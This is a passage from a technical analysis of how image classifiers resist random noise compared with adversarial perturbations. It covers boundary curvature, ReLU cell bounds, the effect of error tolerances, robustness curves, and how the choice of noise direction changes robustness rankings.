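The proof works in the plane that contains the shortest path to the boundary and the chosen perturbation. If θ is the angle between them, the distance to a flat boundary along the perturbation is r/cos θ. Curvature can shorten this distance by a fraction of at most 0.625·rκ·tan²θ or lengthen it by a fraction of at most 2.25·rκ·tan²θ. For a random subspace, tan²θ is about d/m, which explains the factor m/d in the condition.

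This condition is extremely strict for a single random direction. With d = 3,072 and δ = 0.05, the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be at least 3.3 million for m = 1, because ζ₂ has to allow for rays nearly parallel to the boundary. The required radius falls to about 260 for m = 30 and about 13 for m = 300, so the theorem is much more informative about subspaces of moderate size than about single random directions.

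It also assumes that the boundary between each pair of classes is smooth. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their boundaries are made of flat pieces that meet at creases. No ball can touch even a slight crease from its narrower side, so κ is infinite and the condition fails. Corners where boundaries with different classes meet do not cause this problem, because the condition applies to each pair of classes separately.

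The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because κ depends on the sharpest bend anywhere, while the effect of curvature along an isotropic ray depends roughly on the average bend. Suppose that near the image the boundary has a radius of curvature of 10 in ten directions and is flat in all the others. A radius of 10 violates the condition even for m = 300. But the average curvature equals that of a sphere with a radius of about 3,000, so by t = 6.7 the boundary has typically shifted by 0.007, or 4% of the adversarial distance, and the flat formula is still nearly right.

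### Other norms and boundaries with creases

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, replaced the limit on curvature with a condition that also allows creases. The condition uses the flat surface that touches the boundary at the point nearest to the image, at distance r. Within a distance η of the image, the boundary must stay between two parallel copies of this surface, at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the image. They call such a boundary locally approximately flat. The bounds for linear classifiers then still hold, with the lower one multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper one by 1 + γ, apart from small changes in the constants for Gaussian noise.

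The boundary has to stay nearly flat over the region that the noise reaches. For Gaussian noise with the same variance in every pixel value, η must be larger than r√d, which is 11 in the CIFAR-10 example. With γ = 0.1, the boundary may deviate from a flat surface by at most 0.02 over that distance. If these distances were in metres, the image would be 20 cm from a boundary that extends 11 m in every direction and is flat to within 2 cm. Franceschi and colleagues note that their results still hold if this condition is met with high probability over the points in the region, so a few narrow spikes don't invalidate them.

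They also use other measures of length. For the maximum-change norm, the noise is uniform between −t and t in each pixel value, and the ratio of noise robustness to adversarial distance is proportional to

(sum of the absolute weights) / (Euclidean length of the weight vector).

This ratio is 1 for a classifier that depends on a single pixel value and √d for one that gives all pixel values equal weight. When only one value matters, random noise is nearly as effective as an attack because both change that value. For weights in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.80√d, or 44 for CIFAR-10. If an attack on such a classifier needs to change every pixel value by one brightness level out of 255, uniform noise needs a range of about ±47 levels to change 5% of predictions.

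Gaussian noise whose strength varies with direction follows a similar rule, and the ratio depends on how much of the noise is directed toward the boundary.

### Are the boundaries of real networks flat enough?

Direct evidence comes from cross-sections. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues plotted the boundaries of three classifiers, each in a plane containing the smallest adversarial perturbation and a random direction. The curves were nearly straight except where boundaries with different classes met. Franceschi and colleagues show similar plots for CaffeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. These planes are relevant because a random ray from the image lies in one of them. But a few plots cannot establish a worst-case limit, and Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate κ itself in so many dimensions. For one classifier, the curvature of the plotted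 curves would satisfy their condition for subspaces of dimension about d/1,000, but not for single directions.

Accurate predictions are another kind of evidence. Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant, 0.72, to a linear classifier of handwritten digits. With the same constant, their formula closely predicted the noise robustness of VGG-19, a deep network, on 200 ImageNet images for all the norms they tried. However, bends in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the noise robustness about the same as for a flat boundary. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, that state-of-the-art networks satisfy the flatness condition.

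Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured how the decision boundary bends. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two small networks, they found the boundary point nearest each image and computed the principal curvatures there, which describe how the boundary bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Most were close to zero and a few were large. The strongly curved directions were largely the same for different images. The researchers took the subspace spanned by 200 of these directions and measured how much of various perturbations lay inside it. For random noise, the part inside had 0.25 of the total length, as the √(m/d) rule predicts for 200 out of 3,072 dimensions. For adversarial perturbations, the figure was 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in the other, so these perturbations lay much more along the curved directions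 than random noise did.

Paiton and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2026 with a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Curvature was much smaller in random subspaces than in subspaces built from adversarial perturbations. It was also smaller after adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. To calculate curvature, they had to replace the network's ReLUs with a smooth alternative, so they did not directly measure the creased boundaries that ReLUs produce.

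Both studies found that the average curvature near ordinary images tends to be negative, but the implications for random rays are unclear. Under the formula in the 2017 study, a negative value means the boundary bends towards the image, as in the first sphere, so rays would cross it sooner than the flat formula predicts. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as bowing inward towards the image, which could mean either that the boundary bulges towards the image or that it closes in around it. Both studies also measured curvature at the nearest boundary point, whereas a typical ray crosses the boundary at dozens of times the adversarial distance, where its shape may be quite different.

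According to *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), flatness also explains only part of a network's vulnerability to universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that change its predictions on most images. Explaining the rest requires curvature. This is compatible with the √d law for isotropic noise, since a few sharply curved directions can help an attacker a great deal while having very little effect along a random ray.

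### A bound for deep ReLU networks

Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, avoids assumptions about curvature by using the structure of ReLU networks. Each unit switches between two linear rules, and the points where units switch divide the input space into cells. No unit switches inside a cell, so the network is linear there. The final unit's output determines which of the two classes an input gets, and its switching points also count as cell boundaries, so every cell lies entirely in one class. The number of cells can be very large, but each has at most n flat faces, where n is the number of units.

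A random step can change the prediction only if it leaves the image's cell, and to do that it must cross one of these faces. For each face the spherical-cap argument limits the chance of crossing, and adding up the n limits gives

chance that the prediction stays the same ≥ 1 − n × exp(−a²d / 2t²)

where t is the length of the step and a is the distance from the image to the nearest cell wall. The bound holds for any weights, trained or random, and for any arrangement of the units into layers. The number of units has only a mild effect. With 10,000 units and d = 3,072, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of an unchanged prediction for steps up to 11 times a. With a single unit, it does so for steps up to 23 times a.

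The bound may be of little use because a could be very small. The nearest of thousands of cell walls may be extremely close to the image, though crossing most walls leaves the prediction unchanged. If a were 0.001, the guarantee for 10,000 units would reach only to about 0.011. That would add nothing for an image with an adversarial distance of 0.2, whose prediction is already certain to stay the same up to that distance. Kůrková's paper contains no measurements of a on trained networks, and without them it is impossible to tell how often the bound is useful.

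Kůrková concludes that robustness grows rapidly with the input dimension. This is true if a and t stay fixed as d increases. If the noise per pixel value stays fixed instead, t² grows in proportion to d and cancels the improvement in the bound.

The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with two classes. Kůrková states that the argument does not extend to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. However, a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero or equal, so the cell argument seems to apply if n counts the units at every position. That would make n much larger, but the guaranteed distance depends on n only through its logarithm. The unknown distance to the nearest cell wall would remain the main obstacle.

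## How the error tolerance changes the result

The error-preserving step ends when the number of new errors first exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance therefore determines how many of the images' crossing distances, starting from the shortest, the step can exceed. The choice of tolerance matters little if all images are about equally far from the decision boundary, but it can change the result by a factor of five or more if a few images are much closer than the rest.

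### Which images the step describes

The formula for a single image near a flat boundary gives the chance that a random step of length t crosses it. Averaging that chance over a dataset gives the expected rise in error:

rise in error at t ≈ average over all images of 1 − Φ(r√d / t)

where r is the adversarial distance of each image. Suppose the input dimension d is 3,072 and a classifier gets every image right at first. One tenth of the images are fragile, with an adversarial distance of 0.1, and the rest are robust, with an adversarial distance of 1.0. Then

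rise in error at t ≈ 0.1 × (1 − Φ(5.54 / t)) + 0.9 × (1 − Φ(55.4 / t))

and the step depends on the tolerance as follows:

| Tolerance (percentage points) | Error-preserving step | Share of the new errors on fragile images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 1 | 4.3 | 100% |
| 3 | 10.6 | 100% |
| 5 | 23.9 | 82% |
| 10 | 36.1 | 44% |

With a tolerance of 1 point, the step ends when a tenth of the fragile images have crossed the boundary. Almost none of the robust images have crossed by then, so their distance from the boundary doesn't affect the result. That distance does affect the result with a tolerance of 5 points. Half of all directions never reach a flat boundary, so the fragile images can add at most 5 points of error however long the step is, and the remaining errors have to come from robust images.

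If the robust images' distance from the boundary doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, the 1-point step stays at 4.3 and the 5-point step rises from 23.9 to 43.7. If instead the fragile images' distance halves from 0.1 to 0.05, the 1-point step also halves, to 2.2, but the 5-point step only falls to 21.9. With a small tolerance, the step reflects the inputs nearest the boundary, so measuring typical images requires a larger tolerance.

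The average adversarial distance in this example is 0.91. If every image were at that distance, the steps at the two tolerances would be 21.7 and 30.7, a ratio of 1.4. In the mixed dataset, the ratio is 5.5. Reporting the step at two tolerances therefore takes little extra work and shows whether a few fragile images determine the result.

The longer steps in the table are not reliable predictions for real classifiers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 23.9 amounts to noise with a standard deviation of 0.43 in every value, which pushes many values outside the valid range. The boundary is also unlikely to stay flat over such a distance.

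### Percentage points or a share of the base error

A tolerance in percentage points allows the same number of new errors whatever the base error is. A relative tolerance allows fewer as the classifier gets better. In a batch of 250 images, the two versions of a 5% tolerance work out like this:

| Base error | Images right at the start | New errors allowed, 5 points | New errors allowed, 5% of base error |
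|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 12 | 11 |
| 50% | 125 | 12 | 6 |
| 10% | 225 | 12 | 1 |
| 4% | 240 | 12 | 0 |
| 0% | 250 | 12 | 0 |

The absolute and relative versions of the tolerance almost agree for a network that guesses among ten classes, but they diverge for good classifiers. The 2018 wording fits both, and so does Philipp and Carbonell's requirement that networks with an error of about 90% have finite results. The error of such a network can rise by only 10 more points, so 5% is just one of many values that would meet this requirement, along with any other absolute tolerance below 10 points or relative tolerance below about 11%.

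For an accurate classifier, a relative tolerance makes the result depend on one or two images. With a tolerance of 5% and a batch of 250 images, a classifier with a base error of 10% starts with 25 errors and is allowed one more, so the step ends at the second new error. Below a base error of 8%, the classifier starts with fewer than 20 errors, 5% of which is less than one, so the step ends at the first new error. Because of this rounding, two classifiers with the same short crossing distances can get different results. If one starts with 20 errors and the other with 19, only the first is allowed a new error, and its step will usually be longer.

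When the first failure ends the step, the result also depends on batch size, because a larger batch is more likely to include a very fragile image moving in a direction that causes an error. In the two-group example, the typical result with no errors allowed is 9.2 for batches of 25 images, 2.9 for batches of 250 and 2.0 for batches of 2,500, and it keeps falling as the batch grows. With a tolerance of 5 points, the result settles near 23.9 because the number of allowed errors grows with the batch. With a relative tolerance, the result also settles eventually if the base error is above zero, but this can take very large batches. For a classifier with a base error of 1%, allowing even one error requires a batch of about 2,000 images.

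With an absolute tolerance, the result still depends on which batch is drawn. In the two-group example, the middle 80% of results for single batches of 250 would run from about 3 to 7 with a tolerance of 1 point, and from about 14 to 30 with a tolerance of 5 points. Taking the median over many batches, as Philipp and Carbonell did, removes much of this variation.

The problem with relative tolerances may affect median error sensitivity, the 2021 version of the measure. Philipp used a relative tolerance and applied the measure to networks trained to minimise their training error. If the batches came from the training set, as they did for the noise-corrupted error in the same work, many may have contained few errors or none. For a batch without errors, the error limit is zero at any relative tolerance, so the result depends on the first image to fail. This probably did little harm to Philipp's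 comparison, because the sensitivities spanned up to nine orders of magnitude and changing the tolerance might move a result by a factor of two or five. But among well-trained classifiers of similar quality, a factor of two could reverse the ranking.

### Comparing classifiers with different base errors

Even with an absolute tolerance, the result depends on the classifier's accuracy, because only correctly classified images can become new errors. Suppose that every correctly classified image is 0.2 from a flat boundary. For the error to rise by 5 points, 5.6% of these images must fail if the base error is 10%, but 25% must fail if it is 80%. The random steps needed are 7.0 and 16.4 long, respectively. The less accurate classifier therefore appears more than twice as robust, although its correctly classified images are no further from the boundary.

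Correcting a classifier's mistakes can also shorten the step. Suppose classifier A is the one from the two-group example, which gets every image right, and classifier B differs only in getting all the fragile images wrong. B's base error is then 10%, and only its robust images can add to that.

| Rule for ending the step | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises by 1 point | 4.3 | 24.2 |
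| Error rises by 5 points | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Total error reaches 15% | 46.5 | 34.8 |

B has the longer step at both tolerances, even though A makes fewer errors at every distance. This is because B already misclassifies some images before they are moved, so the test doesn't count them as new errors. This is likely in practice, since the extra images that a slightly better classifier gets right are often ones it gets right by a small margin.

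A ranks ahead of B when the limit is on total error, as in the last row. This limit suits a user who needs the error to stay below a certain level, but it gives no result for a classifier whose error starts above it. If only images that both classifiers get right are used, A and B tie. That comparison is sensible for the narrower question of how stable their shared correct predictions are.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compares ranks instead. It orders a set of models by accuracy on clean images and again at a given noise level, and counts a rise in rank as a sign of robustness. If accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as noise increases, two models swap places at

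noise level = (difference in clean accuracy) / (difference in accuracy lost per unit of noise).

If one model starts at 95% accuracy and loses 2 points per unit of distance, and another starts at 92% and loses 1 point per unit, the first falls behind after 3 units. However, a model's change in rank depends on which other models are in the set, and the model that starts in first place cannot rise. The paper warns against reading the size of a rank change as a measure of robustness, and compares architectures in pairs.

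### Counting changed predictions instead of errors

Counting changed predictions instead of errors removes the problem of base errors. Every classifier then starts at zero, so a 5% tolerance can only mean that 5% of predictions may change. The test needs no labels, and a network that guesses has a finite result even with a large tolerance, unless its predictions hardly ever change. The reason given in 2018 for keeping the tolerance small would no longer apply.

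Counting changed predictions has the drawback of treating a change from a wrong prediction to a right one as a failure. A classifier that gives every image the same label also gets a perfect score, as it does with path error. Changed predictions are a good measure of stability, but they have to be reported alongside the base error.

*Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) analyses such a count for inputs X that follow a standard normal distribution. It mixes in independent noise U from the same distribution:

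X_δ = √(1 − δ) · X + √δ · U

The noise sensitivity is the probability that X and X_δ receive different predictions. The paper proves that, for a smooth boundary between two equally likely classes, this probability grows in proportion to √δ when δ is small. If the boundary is flat and passes through the centre of the distribution, the probability is about √δ/π. Noise a tenth as large as the spread of the inputs (δ = 0.01) therefore changes about 3% of predictions.

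The step grows in proportion to a small tolerance when some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so cutting the tolerance to a fifth also cuts the step to about a fifth. In the two-group example, where no image is closer than 0.1 to the boundary, cutting the tolerance from 1 point to 0.1 points reduces the step only from 4.3 to 2.4. The effect of changing a small tolerance therefore depends on how many images lie very close to the boundary, which cannot be determined from a single step.

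### Whole curves and where they cross

Plotting error against perturbation size avoids having to choose a single tolerance. The error-preserving step for a given tolerance is the distance at which the curve reaches that tolerance. For random directions, computing the whole curve takes little more computation than finding a single step. The search can continue past the tolerance and record the distance at which each image is first misclassified, and sorting those distances gives the step for every tolerance.

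If two classifiers have the same base error but their curves of error against step length cross, their ranking depends on the tolerance. The classifier with the longer step at error levels below the crossing has the shorter step at levels above it.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show that this happens with adversarial perturbations. Their robustness curve gives, for each distance, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong somewhere within that distance. They compared small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using the maximum-change norm. Four of the networks had different kinds of robust training: adversarial training, a robust loss function, and two methods that push the boundary away from the training images (margin training). One of the margin methods also included adversarial training, and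 the other aimed at several norms at once. The errors at three perturbation sizes were:

| Largest change per value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Both sizes are within the range researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so a paper that reported only one of them could rank adversarial training first or last. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 used a single size and only five examined a wide range.

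The error curves of two classifiers can also provably cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of distances with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every distance on the first list and the other has the lower error at every distance on the second. The construction needs only points on a number line, with one class on the left, the other on the right and a wide gap between them. One classifier puts its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge, so neither makes any errors at first. As the perturbations grow, the first classifier misclassifies points from the left and the second misclassifies points from the right. Staggering the distances of these points from the boundaries makes the two classifiers alternate in having the lower error.

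The theorem also holds for random directions. A number line has only two directions, so a random step goes towards the nearby boundary half the time. Both error curves are therefore half as high as the adversarial ones over the relevant distances, and they cross at the same distances.

Curves also help show when a network has been trained for one particular test. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 had curves that bent near 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that the training may have moved the boundary just beyond the tested distance. A single measurement at 0.1 would not show the bend.

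Readers of a curve still need to know which distances matter. One guide is the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class. Risse and colleagues measured this for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1 and found Euclidean distances from 3.61 to 18.57. In the two-group example, the 5-point step of 23.9 is longer than all of these distances, and the 1-point step of 4.3 is near the bottom of the range. The comparison gives only a rough idea of scale, because a random step of 4.3 is very unlikely to lead towards an image of another class.

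The rankings of newer robust models also change with the size of the perturbations. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied this size in a standard set of attacks on 20 models for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. When perturbations were measured by Euclidean length, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. With the maximum-change norm, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. For that norm, though, they saw two models swap order only once at perturbations larger than the usual test size.

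Scionis and colleagues replace the single size with an area. They compute the area under each model's curve of accuracy against perturbation size, then divide it by the area for an imaginary model that has, for each image, the longest distance to an error among all the models. A score of 1 means that no other model in the set does better on any image. The area under such a curve equals the average distance to an error, counting images that start out wrong as zero. This works for adversarial distances, which are finite. For random directions and flat boundaries, the average is infinite, so the area would need a maximum distance, and the ranking could depend on that maximum instead. The score also changes when the set of models changes.

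### Expected viable performance

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, combine an area with a minimum accuracy. They argue that differences between classifiers do not matter once both are too inaccurate to use. Their measure, expected viable performance, is the area under the accuracy curve from zero up to the distance D at which accuracy first falls below a viability threshold τ:

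expected viable performance = area under the accuracy curve from 0 to D

For example, suppose one classifier starts at 95% accuracy and loses 10 percentage points per unit of distance, while another starts at 90% and loses 2.5. With a threshold of 85%, the first meets the threshold up to a distance of 1 and scores 0.90, while the second meets it up to a distance of 2 and scores 1.75. With a threshold of 92%, the first scores 0.28 and the second scores zero, because its accuracy starts below the threshold.

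Accuracy lies between τ and 1 in the viable range, so the score lies between τ × D and D. At high thresholds, the score is nearly the same as D, which is an error-preserving step with a limit on total error. This limit avoids rewarding a classifier for mistakes it makes before any perturbation. But the choice of threshold can still change which classifier scores highest. McCoppin and colleagues compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained versions on CIFAR-10, using adversarial perturbations. The normally trained network scored highest for thresholds above about 95%. The version trained against perturbations of length 0.25 scored highest between 85% and 95%, and the versions trained against longer perturbations scored highest at lower thresholds.

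McCoppin and colleagues say that the threshold should come from the costs and benefits of the application. They give the example of a postal sorting system that stops saving money if more than 5% of its readings are wrong. For cases without such information, they suggest a default based on the number of classes C:

τ = 1/C + 0.5 × √((1/C)(1 − 1/C))

The default tolerance requires an accuracy of 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for 1,000. These levels are clearly above guessing but far below what most users would accept. The default would also give a score of zero to the networks with 90% error that Philipp and Carbonell wanted to include.

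According to McCoppin and colleagues, a related measure called the accuracy-robustness area has no viability threshold and counts only accuracy above the level of guessing. Another related measure, from the software tool ROBY, divides the range of perturbations in which accuracy stays above a threshold by the full range that the user considers plausible. ROBY's results are comparable only if everyone uses the same full range.

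### Fixing the noise and bounding the error

Levene and Harris approach the curve from the other side. They fix the noise level σ and find the smallest value θ for which

probability that the error under noise is at most θ ≥ 95%.

They estimate θ by drawing noise many times on the same test set and averaging the error over all its inputs for each draw. The 95% refers to these repeated draws. In a large test set, the average error should vary little between draws, so θ will be close to the ordinary average error under noise. θ does not bound the chance of a rare failure on a new image, and bounding that chance would require a different sampling argument.

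Levene and Harris measure classification error with the Brier score, which compares the probabilities a network gives each class with the correct answer. A perfect prediction scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong class scores 1. Because the score depends on these probabilities, it can rise before any predicted class changes.

For MNIST, the researchers used a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and ten outputs. On 1,000 test images, balanced across the ten digits, its accuracy was 97.9% and its Brier score was 0.0137. They raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, scaling the noise by each input value's standard deviation. They repeated the test with each value having a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of receiving noise. They then divided θ by the noise-free error and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the results.

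With noise on every pixel value, the fitted curve reaches twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.15. The curve's knee, the point before its steepest part where it bends upwards most sharply, is at σ = 0.19, where the error is 2.8 times the noise-free error. With noise on a quarter of the values, the error doubles at σ = 0.46.

Dividing by the noise-free error brings back the problem with relative tolerances, which can make a network look more robust because it starts with a higher error. The MNIST network's score only has to reach 0.027 to double. The same study includes a network that predicts heart disease, with a noise-free score of 0.106, nearly eight times the MNIST network's. That score does not quite double even at σ = 1. Judged by doubling, the heart disease network is far more robust than the MNIST network, largely because of its much higher starting error.

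Levene and Harris also compare the five datasets in their study with an index that rescales every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1. For each pair of curves, it measures the share of the noise range over which one lies below the other, and then averages these shares. The results with noise on all numeric inputs show how much depends on the criterion:

| Dataset | σ at which the error doubles | σ at the knee | Index (higher is more robust) |
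|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | above 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The network for cancer deaths ranks first on the index, yet its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's. The MNIST network ranks last on the index, third by the noise level at which error doubles, and third by the position of the knee. Rescaling removes the height of each curve, so the index measures only how early a network's error rises relative to its own eventual maximum. The cancer and flu networks predict quantities from a single input and use squared error, so comparing them with image classifiers is doubtful in any case.

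## How the choice of random directions changes the result

The √d law applies to isotropic directions, but Philipp and Carbonell used covariance-shaped ones. The choice of directions can make a tenfold or larger difference in how far inputs can move before errors rise, and it can reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

### Directions that follow the data

Philipp and Carbonell wanted each direction to lead from an input towards the edge of the region the data occupy. Real data have no sharp edge, so they used a normal distribution with the same covariance as the data.

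Suppose an image is at distance r from a flat boundary. Let n be the unit vector that points straight at the boundary, Σ the covariance of the data and u a random direction drawn with that covariance. Moving the image by c × u brings it c × nᵀu closer to the boundary, where nᵀu is the component of u along n. This component is normal with mean 0 and variance nᵀΣn, which is the variance of the data along n. The image therefore crosses at

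c = r / (√(nᵀΣn) × Z) if Z is positive,

where Z is standard normal. The length of u is roughly √trace(Σ), where the trace is the total variance of the data. Multiplying c by this length gives

crossing distance ≈ r × √(trace(Σ) / nᵀΣn) / Z.

The factor √d has become the square root of trace(Σ) divided by nᵀΣn. If all input values vary independently with variance 1, the trace is d, nᵀΣn is 1 and the factor is √d again. For 3,072 input values with an average variance of 1, the trace is 3,072 and the factor depends on which way the boundary faces:

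| Variance of the data towards the boundary | Factor | Length at which 5% of directions have crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 554 | 337 × r |
| 1 | 55 | 34 × r |
| 100 | 5.5 | 3.4 × r |

With isotropic directions, all three rows would have a factor of 55.

The choice of random directions can reverse a ranking of classifiers. Suppose classifier A's boundary is at distance 1 in a direction where the variance is 100, and classifier B's is at distance 0.2 in a direction where the variance is 0.01. In isotropic directions, 5% of images have crossed the boundary at length 34 for A and 6.7 for B, so A is five times as robust. In covariance-shaped directions, the lengths are 3.4 for A and 67 for B, so B is twenty times as robust.

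The formula for c does not include the trace, so a step measured in c depends on how many standard deviations of the data lie between an image and the boundary. A step in isotropic directions depends instead on the ordinary distance between them.

If a boundary faces a random direction, nᵀΣn averages trace(Σ)/d, and the factor is again about √d. The two kinds of direction should therefore give similar results for networks that have not yet learned to rely on particular patterns. Philipp's results for 15 untrained, fully connected architectures are consistent with this. The related measure of linear approximation, which uses the same kind of direction, was nearly identical for CIFAR-10 images and for inputs with independent normal values.

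### Smooth patterns and fine detail

In photographs, the variance is spread very unevenly across directions. If two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance is 1.9 in the direction that brightens both equally and 0.1 in the direction that brightens one and darkens the other by the same amount. Across a whole image, such correlations put most of the variance into smooth, large-scale patterns, such as a bright top half or an overall blue tint, and very little into fine detail.

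In Philipp and Carbonell's normalised CIFAR-10 images, 810 of the 3,072 dimensions hold 99% of the variance. If the average variance across all dimensions is 1, the average is about 3.8 for these 810 and about 0.014 for the other 2,262. The factor is then about 29 for a boundary that faces a typical direction among the 810, and about 480 for one that faces a typical direction among the rest.

Another way to describe this is by spatial frequency, the number of times a striped pattern repeats across an image. Smooth patterns have low frequencies and fine detail has high ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the frequency content of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found it concentrated at low frequencies. Independent noise in each pixel is spread evenly over all frequencies. Covariance-shaped noise is concentrated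 at low frequencies, as the images are, so it looks like soft blotches of light and colour.

A classifier that relies on fine texture will look fragile in isotropic directions and robust in covariance-shaped ones. Moving an image in a covariance-shaped direction adds blotches that hardly disturb the texture, even when they are much more visible to people than isotropic noise.

### Normal draws and fixed lengths

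The 2018 directions start from vectors of random length, unlike the 2021 directions. This length is independent of a vector's orientation, so it makes some directions longer and others shorter, and these effects mostly cancel out across a batch.

For a flat boundary, the difference between fixed-length vectors and normal draws can be calculated exactly and is the same for every covariance. With two input values, the scale c at which 5% of directions have crossed the boundary is 18% larger for fixed-length vectors. With 40 values, the smallest input size in the 2018 study, the two scales differ by less than 0.2%. The difference is larger at very small tolerances, because they depend on rare draws that point almost straight at the boundary. At a tolerance of 0.1%, it is about 4% for 40 values. With 810 values, it is negligible at any tolerance a batch of 250 images can measure.

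Fixing a direction's length before shaping it doesn't fix its length afterwards. If a single smooth pattern accounts for 30% of the variance and the rest is spread over many patterns, the lengths of the finished directions vary by about a fifth, whether or not they were fixed before shaping. For isotropic normal draws with 3,072 values, lengths vary by only 1.3%. Multiplying c by √trace(Σ) therefore gives only a rough length for an individual perturbation, and accurate Euclidean lengths require measuring each one.

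Covariance-shaped directions are also harder to produce. Philipp notes that estimating the full covariance takes more computation than estimating its trace, and that it is unclear how errors in the individual entries add up. The covariance has 4.7 million distinct entries for CIFAR-10 and 11 billion for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers.

One can draw a random direction without storing the covariance matrix by subtracting the average image from each of N training images, multiplying each difference by its own standard normal number, adding the products and dividing by √N. The result is normally distributed with exactly the covariance of those images. Using the difference between one randomly chosen image and the average image takes less computation, and Philipp and Carbonell did this to compute their nonlinearity coefficient. This difference also has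 the right covariance, but it is not normally distributed, and moving an input along it looks like fading in another photograph.

### Rescaled and duplicated inputs

Multiplying every blue value in a dataset by ten and dividing the classifier's weights for blue by ten leaves its predictions unchanged. Covariance-shaped noise also becomes ten times stronger in blue, so the step in c doesn't change. Isotropic noise stays the same strength in every value, so its effect through the blue values falls to a tenth, and the classifier may appear more robust. With covariance-shaped noise, the step stays the same under any reversible linear change of the inputs, provided the weights compensate for the change and the covariance is recalculated.

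Duplicating inputs has a similar effect. Enlarge a 32 by 32 image to 64 by 64 by turning each pixel into a block of four identical ones, and let the classifier average each block before doing anything else. Again the predictions do not change, but the distances do:

| Quantity | Change after enlarging |
|---|---|
| Distance between two images | doubles |
| Adversarial distance | doubles |
| Step in isotropic directions, as a length | quadruples |
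| Step in covariance-shaped directions, in c | unchanged |

Suppose each pixel of an image is replaced by four copies, and the classifier averages them before classifying the image. Isotropic noise is independent in the four copies, so averaging halves its standard deviation. The noise in each pixel must then be twice as strong to have the same effect, and since there are four times as many pixels, the noise vector becomes four times as long. Distances between images only double, so relative to them the classifier looks twice as robust as before. Covariance-shaped noise is identical in all four copies, so averaging doesn't change it, and the classifier looks as robust as before relative to those distances.

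Philipp and Carbonell wanted measures that are unaffected by changes such as duplicating the inputs. They duplicated the inputs of a five-layer network, adjusted the initial weights and learning rate of its first layer, and retrained it. The test error and the nonlinearity coefficient hardly changed, but a common measure based on the size of gradient components shrank. They did not repeat this test for the error-preserving step, but its definition makes it invariant when the directions are covariance-shaped.

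### One direction per image and the number of draws

Using one random direction for a whole batch, instead of a separate one for each image, would save memory but make the result much less stable. For example, a linear classifier might have 3,072 input values and two equally common classes, with every image 0.2 from the boundary. With separate isotropic directions, 5% of the images have crossed the boundary by length 6.7, and this varies little from batch to batch. With a shared direction, all the images of one class cross at the same length and the others never cross, so the error jumps from 0% to 50%. The length at which it jumps depends on a single random number. Its median is 16.4, and the middle 80% of draws range from 6.7 to 88.

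Averaging the error curves from many shared directions would give the same curve as using separate directions, but taking the median of the steps does not give the same result. Shared directions are still useful for checking whether one noise pattern harms many images, such as the pattern that a camera's faulty pixels might add to every photograph.

Taking the median over more draws of random directions makes the result more stable. For a batch of 250 images at equal distances from flat boundaries, with no initial errors and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the standard deviation of a single result is about 8% of its value. The standard deviation falls to about 3% for the median of ten independent results and about 1% for the median of 100. Both are much smaller than the 26% spacing of the 2018 grid. In the earlier example with fragile and robust images, single results have a standard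 deviation of roughly 30%, so it is about 12% for the median of ten and about 4% for the median of 100.

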